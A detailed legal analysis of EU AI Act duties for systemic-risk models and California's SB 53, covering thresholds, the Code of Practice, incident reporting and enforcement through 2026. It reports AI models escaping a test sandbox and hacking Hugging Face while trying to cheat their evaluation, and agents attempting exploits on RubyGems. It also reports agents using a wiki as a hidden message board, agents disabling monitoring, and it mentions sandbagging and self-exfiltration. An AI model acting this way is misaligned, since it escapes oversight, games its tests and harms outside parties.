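Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" change the 10^25 threshold, or add benchmarks to it, when this is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, a measure that it adopts under powers granted by the Parliament and the Council. Either institution can block the act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

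The Commission had planned to review the threshold in 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still set it at 10^25. The Commission's reading of the definition suggests that the threshold should rise. If high-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models at the time, a threshold at a fiftieth of the largest known training run is too low to identify them. Efficiency gains, however, are a reason to lower the threshold.

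### The lower line at 10^23

These rules apply only to general-purpose models, which the Act defines without a compute figure. They must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers can't easily check a model against that wording, so the Commission's guidelines offer an indicative test. A model is normally general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

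The figure comes from a recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the Act) which says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should count as general. A model with a billion parameters reaches 10^23 operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, by the 6PD formula. The Commission had proposed a different figure in its consultation that spring, but changed it after deciding that some of its reference models, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

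The test has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech passes because it generates text, but it isn't general-purpose if transcription is all it does well. The same is true of a model that only sharpens images. A chess or weather model fails the test regardless of training compute if it generates none of the listed kinds of output. A model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is still general-purpose if it can perform a wide range of tasks competently.

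The two EU figures therefore differ in legal force. The 10^25 threshold is in the Act and creates a presumption that the provider has to rebut. The 10^23 figure is the Commission's working interpretation, which the Commission can revise without amending the Act and the EU's Court of Justice could reject. Counting it as a second European compute threshold would overstate its status, although in practice most developers can use it to tell whether they have any duties.

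Those duties are mainly about documents. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and give information to companies that want to build the model into their products. The technical documentation covers the model's design, training and testing, and the computing resources and energy used. The provider also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to recognise and respect rights holders' refusals to allow data mining of their works. It must also publish a summary of the training content, following the AI Office's template.

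A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before putting the model on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

### What open-source developers lose above 10^25

Open-source developers do not have to prepare the technical documentation, provide the information for other companies or appoint an EU representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary, because releasing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. They lose all three exemptions if the model is in the systemic-risk category.

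| Duty | General-purpose model | The same, open-source | Model with systemic risk, open-source or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU representative, for providers outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
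| Notification of the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Assessing and reducing systemic risks (Article 55) | No | No | Yes |

Many models that people call open would not qualify for the exemptions anyway. To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, and the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model. A research-only licence does not meet this condition, nor does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. The guidelines do allow proportionate restrictions on dangerous uses.

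The developer also can't make money from access to the model. For the Commission, making money includes advertising on the only site that hosts the model and, in most cases, collecting personal data in return for access. The developer can still charge for optional support.

Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, but the model was trained with well over 10^25 FLOP, the higher threshold. It is therefore presumed to be a systemic-risk model and does not qualify for the open-source exemptions, whatever its licence. Meta could regain them only by persuading the Commission that the model does not belong in the systemic-risk category.

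### When the duties began

The classification procedure and the duties in Articles 53 to 55 took effect on 2 August 2025, so the Commission could accept arguments and designate models a year before it could fine anyone. It expected companies already training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model for later release to notify it within two weeks, by 16 August.

Providers of models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. They don't have to retrain those models to correct past practice if doing so is impossible or would be a disproportionate burden, but they must disclose and justify any gaps that remain.

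This transition period may also cover new versions of older models. The guidelines apply it to a model's "entire lifecycle", and they treat everything a provider builds on the same main training run as one model. On that reading, a provider could use a training run from before August 2025 to release a much-improved version in 2026 and still have until August 2027 to comply. A version built on a new main training run would not get this extra time, but developers now get many of their improvements from later stages of training.

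The 2026 amendments, often called the AI omnibus, did not change these dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It amended three parts of the timetable in Article 113 but not point (b), which sets the date for Chapter V. It also rewrote one paragraph of Article 111 and added another, but kept the paragraph that gives older models until 2027, as the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 111* shows. Its only change to Chapter V concerned how the Commission assesses codes of practice. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* also concludes that the regulation does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

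### Models used only inside a company

It is less clear whether any of these duties apply to a model that a company trains but never offers to anyone else. The Act applies to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, which means supplying them for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). It excludes research, testing and development before a model is placed on the market. On this basis, *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

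In its guidelines, the Commission interprets "placed on the market" to include a model used for internal processes, if these are essential for providing a product or service to others or if they affect people's rights in the EU. For example, a bank that used its own model to decide on loans would probably be covered, even if no customer ever saw the model.

Recital 97 exempts purely internal uses that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The European Commission therefore considers that the exemption does not cover these models. If that is correct, a company that used such a model only to speed up its own AI research would have the full set of duties.

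The wording of the articles weighs against that conclusion. For AI systems, the Act covers both placing on the market and "putting into service", which expressly includes a company's own use. For general-purpose models, the same sentence mentions only placing on the market. The legislators evidently knew how to cover own use, but did so only for systems. A recital can help interpret an article, but it can't create a duty that the article leaves out. The Commission has a stronger case when an internal model supports a commercial service, because the model then has at least a link to the market.

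The Court of Justice would have to settle the question. It matters in practice because a company has to notify the Commission when it knows that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before it has decided whether to release the model. Under the guidelines, companies were to submit the first notifications, in August 2025, only for models they intended to put on the market. A company that did not plan to release its model could reasonably have concluded that it did not have to notify the Commission.

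## European Union: the duties that follow, and their enforcement

The provider of a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk has four duties beyond those that apply to all general-purpose models. It must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure adequate cybersecurity (Future of Life Institute, *Article 55*). The Act devotes only one sentence to each duty, and a voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers that do not comply with these duties.

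### What Article 55 fixes and what it leaves open

The provider must evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The evaluation must include documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model cause harm or ignore its safeguards. But Article 55 doesn't list the abilities to test for or set a result that would rule out release. Only a recital, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* prints beside the article, covers timing and the choice of testers. Under that recital, the provider should evaluate the model before it first goes on the market, through internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The reference to standardised protocols presupposes a mature science of testing, which Bommasani and colleagues found lacking in 2025.

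The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks is the broadest of the four. It covers risks at EU level that may come from the development, release or use of the model, so a provider must consider more than misuse by its customers. The article does not set how far a provider must reduce a risk. A provider that halves a very large risk has mitigated it, but may not have done enough to comply.

The provider must document any serious incident and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The article sets no deadline in days. The Act's definition of a serious incident concerns AI systems, and covers malfunctions that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm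 to property or the environment. A break-in by a model that copied files from another company's servers wouldn't obviously fit any of these categories.

Providers must ensure "adequate" cybersecurity protection for both the model and its physical infrastructure. Another recital lists threats to consider, including accidental leaks, theft and attempts to get around the model's safeguards. Neither text specifies which attackers the protection must withstand, though defences that stop a criminal gang may do little against a foreign intelligence service.

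### How the Code of Practice fills the gaps

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these general duties into ten commitments. It is one of the Code's three chapters and concerns only models with systemic risk. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). However, according to the safety and security chapter, following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance.

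A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which describes how the company will assess and reduce systemic risks, when it will test a model during training, and who in the company is responsible. The company also has to estimate in the framework when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. The company sends the AI Office the full framework within five business days of approving it.

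Every signatory must examine four risks: that people could use the model to cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks, or to manipulate large populations or powerful decision-makers, and that people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model. Signatories must also look for further systemic risks, such as major accidents and threats to democratic processes.

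For each of the four risks, the signatory defines measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For cyberattacks, a company might define a lower tier as helping a novice exploit known flaws and a higher one as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. The framework describes the safeguards each tier would require and how the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

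The Code's strictest rule depends on that decision. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks until they are acceptable before it proceeds. Where necessary, it must keep the model off the market, restrict access to it, withdraw it or recall it.

But each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must justify them and include a safety margin in case tests underestimate the model or safeguards fail. It must also keep its framework at the state of the art, which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. These requirements rule out a careless framework, but two companies with equally dangerous models could both follow the Code and still reach opposite decisions.

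**Evaluation.** A test can underestimate a model if the testers give it too little time or too few tools, or if the model deliberately underperforms. The Code therefore requires testers to draw out at least as much of the model's capability as the relevant attackers could. Where appropriate, testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code gives 20 business days as adequate for most purposes.

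Independent external evaluators must also test the model before release, a step the Act's recital only suggests. A company can skip this step if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give a suitable number of external evaluators free access, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

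**Security.** Each signatory chooses a security goal, which specifies the attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage their own training, and outside groups without state backing. The Code describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. The signatory must also consider other attackers it expects, but the Code doesn't expressly require defences against foreign states.

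The listed measures include encrypting the weights, keeping a register of every copy and checking at least every six months who has access. A company can substitute other measures that achieve the same objective. It has no security commitment for a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because stealing it would gain a thief little.

**Incidents.** The Code replaces "without undue delay" with reporting deadlines that start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. They apply even if the company only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model caused the harm.

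| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. It must then submit a final report within 60 days of the resolution. For signatories, the Code makes clear that a cybersecurity breach can be reportable, but it doesn't explain how bad a breach must be to count as serious. A near miss, in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, requires no report of its own.

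A company must give the AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. It contains the evaluation results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and any available reports by external evaluators. It also outlines how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

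The public gets much less information, because a signatory publishes only summaries of its framework and Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. The signatory can remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

The Commission lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it complies with the transparency and copyright duties. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

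Epoch AI's list of twelve developers with models above 10^25 FLOP includes six others missing from the Commission's list: ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Nvidia, Saudi Aramco and Zhipu. Their absence doesn't mean they refused to sign, because the Commission adds names as it confirms signatures, and a company with no model on the EU market has little reason to sign.

A company that hasn't signed the Code still has all four duties under Article 55. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", unless it follows a harmonised standard (a European technical standard prepared at the Commission's request). The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with the Code's. Meta, for example, hasn't signed, so the Code's five-day deadline for reporting a cybersecurity breach doesn't bind it, but it would have to persuade the Commission that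 its own procedure is prompt enough.

A harmonised standard would give providers more protection than the Code does. The Act presumes that a provider that follows such a standard complies with the Article 55 duties that the standard covers.

### One model from planning to release

Suppose a company that has signed the Code plans to train a model using 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sell access to it in the EU.

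| Date | What happens | What the company must do | Source of the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | It estimates that training will exceed 10^25 FLOP | **Notify** the Commission by 15 February | Act |
| 15 March | Four weeks have passed since notification | **Act:** have an approved framework. **Notify:** give it to the AI Office by 22 March | Code |
| April to June | Training | **Act:** run short evaluations at the points set in the framework. **Stop** if the risks are unacceptable | Code |
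| July and August | Final tests | **Act:** evaluate the model and assess its risks in full, with external evaluators | Act; external evaluators from the Code |
| 1 September | Release | **Notify:** send the Model Report. **Publish** a summary of the training content and, if necessary, summaries of the framework and report | Training summary from the Act, the rest from the Code |
| 10 October | It learns that the model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | **Notify:** send an initial report by 15 October | Act; five-day deadline from the Code |
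| 1 March 2028 | Six months have passed since release | **Notify:** send an updated Model Report, if this is still one of its most capable models | Code |
| Any time after release | The risks become unacceptable | **Stop:** restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary | Code |

The company might have to stop training well before release. If a short evaluation in May shows that the model has reached the higher cyber tier, the framework requires stronger protection of the weights. The company can't continue training until it has that protection or has made the risk acceptable in some other way. It doesn't need the AI Office's approval to resume.

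Release doesn't require approval either. The AI Office may not see the Model Report until the day the model goes on sale. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later, which in this example means by 22 September. The company must still send an interim report without delay, giving its reasons for going ahead and any developments that materially change the risks.

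A public call for outside testers lasting 20 business days, followed by 20 business days of testing, could take eight weeks, almost all of July and August.

If the company had not signed the Code, only the Act's requirements would bind it. It would still have to notify the Commission in February, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report the October breach if it met the Act's definition of a serious incident. But it wouldn't have a fixed date for a framework or a list of tiers, and it could propose its own way of deciding when to stop.

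### What the Commission could not enforce at the end of 2025

The Commission could not investigate providers, order corrective measures or impose fines until August 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). At the end of 2025, it could therefore ask how a provider was meeting its Article 55 duties, but it could not compel an answer, demand access to the model, require a safeguard or take the model off the market.

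On 2 December 2025, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission was still drafting the procedural rules for investigations, evaluations and sanctions, and that national officials would discuss them on 15 December (*Enforcement of AI models’ rules in preparation by EU Commission*, 2025).

A breach that began in 2025 and continued past 2 August 2026 may now lead to a fine. Fining a provider for conduct that ended before that date would be hard to reconcile with the EU's ban on retroactive penalties. The Commission also can't fine a provider under Article 55 over an older model until the model's transition period ends in August 2027.

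### The powers available since 2 August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers began on schedule (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026; Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). They cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is headquartered (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

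The Commission's mildest power is to request information. Under Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), it can ask for the documents a provider must prepare under Articles 53 and 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider first. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*.

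Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when the provider's information is insufficient to assess compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The law firm CMS noted that the draft procedural rules would let the Commission require access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure it runs on. The Commission's final rules, an implementing regulation, cover both evaluations and proceedings that may lead to fines. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, they entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers took effect.

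Under *Article 93*, which covers corrective measures, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, but the provision for these requests doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission may request measures to reduce a systemic risk only if it has carried out an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". It doesn't need such an evaluation to have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is subject only to the general test that the measure is necessary and appropriate.

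On the wording alone, the Commission could request a recall without an evaluation, though it would need one to request a new safeguard. It would probably carry out an evaluation before a recall anyway, because it might have to convince a court that the recall was proportionate.

These measures are all "requests" under the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. If a provider offers during structured dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can also make that commitment binding (Springlex, 2024).

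Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under *Article 101*. The percentage sets the limit for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €50 million, the limit would be €15 million, which is 30% of its turnover.

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaches the Act, gives incorrect information or refuses access to a model. Under *Article 101*, it must share its preliminary findings, hear the provider and take into account any commitments the provider made under a code of practice. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

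### Enforcement in 2026

The reporting duty faced its first major test in July 2026, just before the enforcement powers began, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. One was OpenAI's flagship, Sol, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation and exploited a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet.

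OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) considers that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. According to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts could be accurate if OpenAI published the post before it contacted the AI Office.

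The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to the news outlet Euractiv that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time.

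According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the safety questions covered protection against theft by people or AI, the access companies give external evaluators, and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules. A company that doesn't answer can expect a second request, after which it risks a fine.

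Virkkunen said some developers of the most advanced models had received requests, while others had not because the Commission was already in close contact with them. She did not name the recipients, but Euronews reported in October that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient. Constantin (2026) relayed the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* without independently verifying it. The requests followed the Hugging Face hack and a case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

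In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, Virkkunen said that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". The requests are confirmed, but she again didn't name any company, so their recipients remain unconfirmed.

OpenAI's Hugging Face report is undisputed, but news coverage conflicts on whether the company also reported an incident in which its agents used a German-language wiki as a message board. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) says the Commission told Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report on the wiki incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from 18 September, says OpenAI had not reported it.

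A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, involving the online software registry RubyGems. Independent researchers had revealed that OpenAI agents targeted the registry in May, including by trying to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that the company couldn't confirm the attempted exploitation.

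Whether OpenAI should have reported the RubyGems incident depends on what the agents did. If they broke in, the Code's five-day deadline could apply. A failed attempt looks more like a near miss, which does not require its own report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly, and the Act defines the term so vaguely that this reading is hard to challenge.

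On 11 September, the day the researchers published their findings, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that providers should get their models under control and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen, who takes the quotation from the news agency AFP, regards it as the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission already had this power under Article 93, and Regnier announced no proceeding to use it.

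By early December 2026, the only formal enforcement steps publicly reported were requests for information. Staffing may limit how much further the Commission can go. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to Stan. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

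The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside systems during tests, also raise the legal question of whether the Act covers such tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers conclude they are outside the Commission's authority, because the Act excludes research and testing before release. Article 55 supports the opposite view, because it expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development.

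The two provisions are compatible if the exclusion applies only to models that have not yet reached the market. A provider would then have to manage the risks of further tests on a model it already sells, but not the risks of testing an unreleased one. On that reading, the Act could cover only part of the Hugging Face hack, if Sol was already on sale in the EU and the other model was not.

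## California: published safety frameworks and incident reports under SB 53

SB 53 applies to a frontier model even if the developer never sells it, and several of its duties cover models that only the company's own staff use. As a result, there has been little of the EU's uncertainty over internal models and testing before release. Arguments in California have been about how much a developer must promise in its safety plan and how much harm an incident must cause before the developer must report it.

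### Two tiers of developer

Under AGORA's copy of the statute, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model, report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not silence or punish certain employees who raise concerns. Large frontier developers have fuller versions of most of these duties. They must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, and send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, summaries of the risks from internal use of their models.

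| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developer, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish and follow one; review it every year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report at release | Basic facts about the model | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of risk assessments, normally every three months |
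| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Nothing further |
| Public statements | Nothing materially false or misleading about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | Nothing materially false or misleading about following its framework |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation or gagging clauses; notice of rights | An anonymous internal channel |
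| Civil penalty under SB 53 | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

Revenue from any business in the previous year counts, including the revenue of affiliates (companies that control the developer, are controlled by it, or share its controlling owner). A research lab with no revenue of its own is therefore a large frontier developer if its parent company sold more than $500 million worth of groceries that year.

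An independent start-up that has raised $10 billion but sold $200 million of services is in the lower tier, because investment isn't revenue. If its sales reach $600 million in 2026, it moves to the upper tier on 1 January 2027, and the statute gives it no grace period to write a framework.

The legislature wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier" and acknowledged that such companies might one day need further legislation. But a start-up that can afford 10^26 operations may well be at the frontier. While its revenue is below the law's threshold, it can train one of the world's most capable models without publishing a plan for controlling it.

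### What developers publish

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime, such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. Bad financial advice from a model would fall outside the definition, even if it cost thousands of people more than $1 billion in savings.

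A framework has to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects. They include the capability levels at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the developer then applies, and its review before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. They also include the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the company's oversight. The statute leaves most of the content to the developer, which can decide how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards.

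In the release report, which the statute calls a transparency report, developers in the lower tier only have to give their website, a way to contact them, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses. They do not have to mention any safety tests. Large frontier developers must also summarise their risk assessments. Either kind of developer can put the information in a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model.

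Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

### A broken promise and a missing one

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty. This clause legally binds a company only to the promises it has chosen to make.

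Suppose two large frontier developers, Alder and Birch, train equally capable models. In its framework, Alder promises that outside biologists will spend four weeks before each release testing whether the model could help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. Birch says in its framework that it consults outside experts when it considers this useful. Both companies fall behind schedule and release their models without any outside testing.

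Alder has violated SB 53. It must state in its release report how far outside evaluators were involved, so an accurate report would provide evidence of the violation, and a false one would be a further violation. Birch has acted lawfully if its report accurately says that no outside evaluators were involved. The state can penalise only Alder, because it made the stronger promise, even though both models pose the same danger to the public.

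Alder might have avoided the violation by changing its framework first. The statute requires it to publish a material change and a justification within 30 days. On a literal reading, Alder could drop the promise on 1 March, release the model on 5 March and publish the change on 31 March. A court might instead hold that the published version binds a company until it publishes a new one.

The clause therefore gives a cautious lawyer reason to recommend vague promises. Publication discourages vagueness, since customers and journalists can compare frameworks and ask why one company dropped a test. That pressure has not kept the strictest commitments in place. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development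 if their models approached certain danger levels. Competition may explain these changes better than SB 53 does, but the law doesn't prevent them.

The first public allegation under the clause came within six weeks of the law taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, about GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model OpenAI released in February. Chief executive Sam Altman had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

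OpenAI answered that its framework's wording was ambiguous and that the framework required those safeguards only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had set out this reading in the safety report released with the model. OpenAI judged that the model lacked such autonomy, although it had no definitive test and relied on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, did not find the framework ambiguous. Encode has an interest in how the law works because it was one of the bill's sponsors, according to a California State Assembly analysis that lists it under its earlier name, Encode Justice.

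SB 53 doesn't specify whose reading of an ambiguous framework prevails. Its ban on misleading claims exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the law has no such exception for failing to follow a framework. OpenAI's good faith might therefore reduce a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation, but it wouldn't settle whether OpenAI had violated the law. In Nolan's account, OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with the law and did not argue that the model was below the compute threshold.

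The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, considered the alleged breach especially embarrassing because the law requires so little of companies, which must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice and be honest about it.

### Who checks

The case began when an outside group read public documents, much as critics of the law had predicted. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the Washington advocacy group ARI, argued that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft would have required large developers to have an annual independent audit from 2030, with a summary going to the Attorney General.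 Legislators removed the audit before passing the bill.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, is more favourable to the law. In Ziosi's account, the law leaves companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while public bodies verify their claims. Ziosi acknowledges that California still needs to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

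So far, SB 53 relies far more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the reports it receives, but the statute gives it no power to inspect a model or order a test. According to Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, the Attorney General can investigate with subpoenas and planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". The hires could improve investigations, but an investigation would still depend on someone first suspecting a breach.

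### Which incidents developers must report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute defines four types of incident, three of which require harm to have already occurred.

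| Type of incident | What the statute requires | The Hugging Face hack of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to the weights, changes them or steals them | Death or bodily injury | Does not fit |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Resulting harm | Does not fit; no reported damage on that scale |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury | Does not fit; no reported injuries |
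| A model uses deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | Materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour | Arguable |

A developer doesn't have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights unless someone is physically hurt. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory has five days to report the same theft. The 24-hour rule has a similar gap, because it covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents. A model that has escaped control and is about to injure someone doesn't count as one until the injury happens, unless it also deceived its developer.

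The state concluded that the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. KQED gives two reasons: the hack did not kill or injure anyone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

The second reason is broader than the statute's exclusion, which applies only to the fourth type of incident, and only to evaluations designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its evaluation to measure hacking skill, and had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. The models then moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network until they reached the internet. Whether this was a "deceptive technique" against OpenAI is debatable, but the fact that it happened during a test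 doesn't settle the question.

Later events fit the fourth type better. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI had to report this if the agents did so deceptively and in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

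The public can't tell whether a particular developer has reported an incident under SB 53. California's public records law doesn't apply to incident reports, and the Office of Emergency Services publishes only anonymised, aggregated information, in annual reports that begin in 2027. No official count for the law's first year exists yet.

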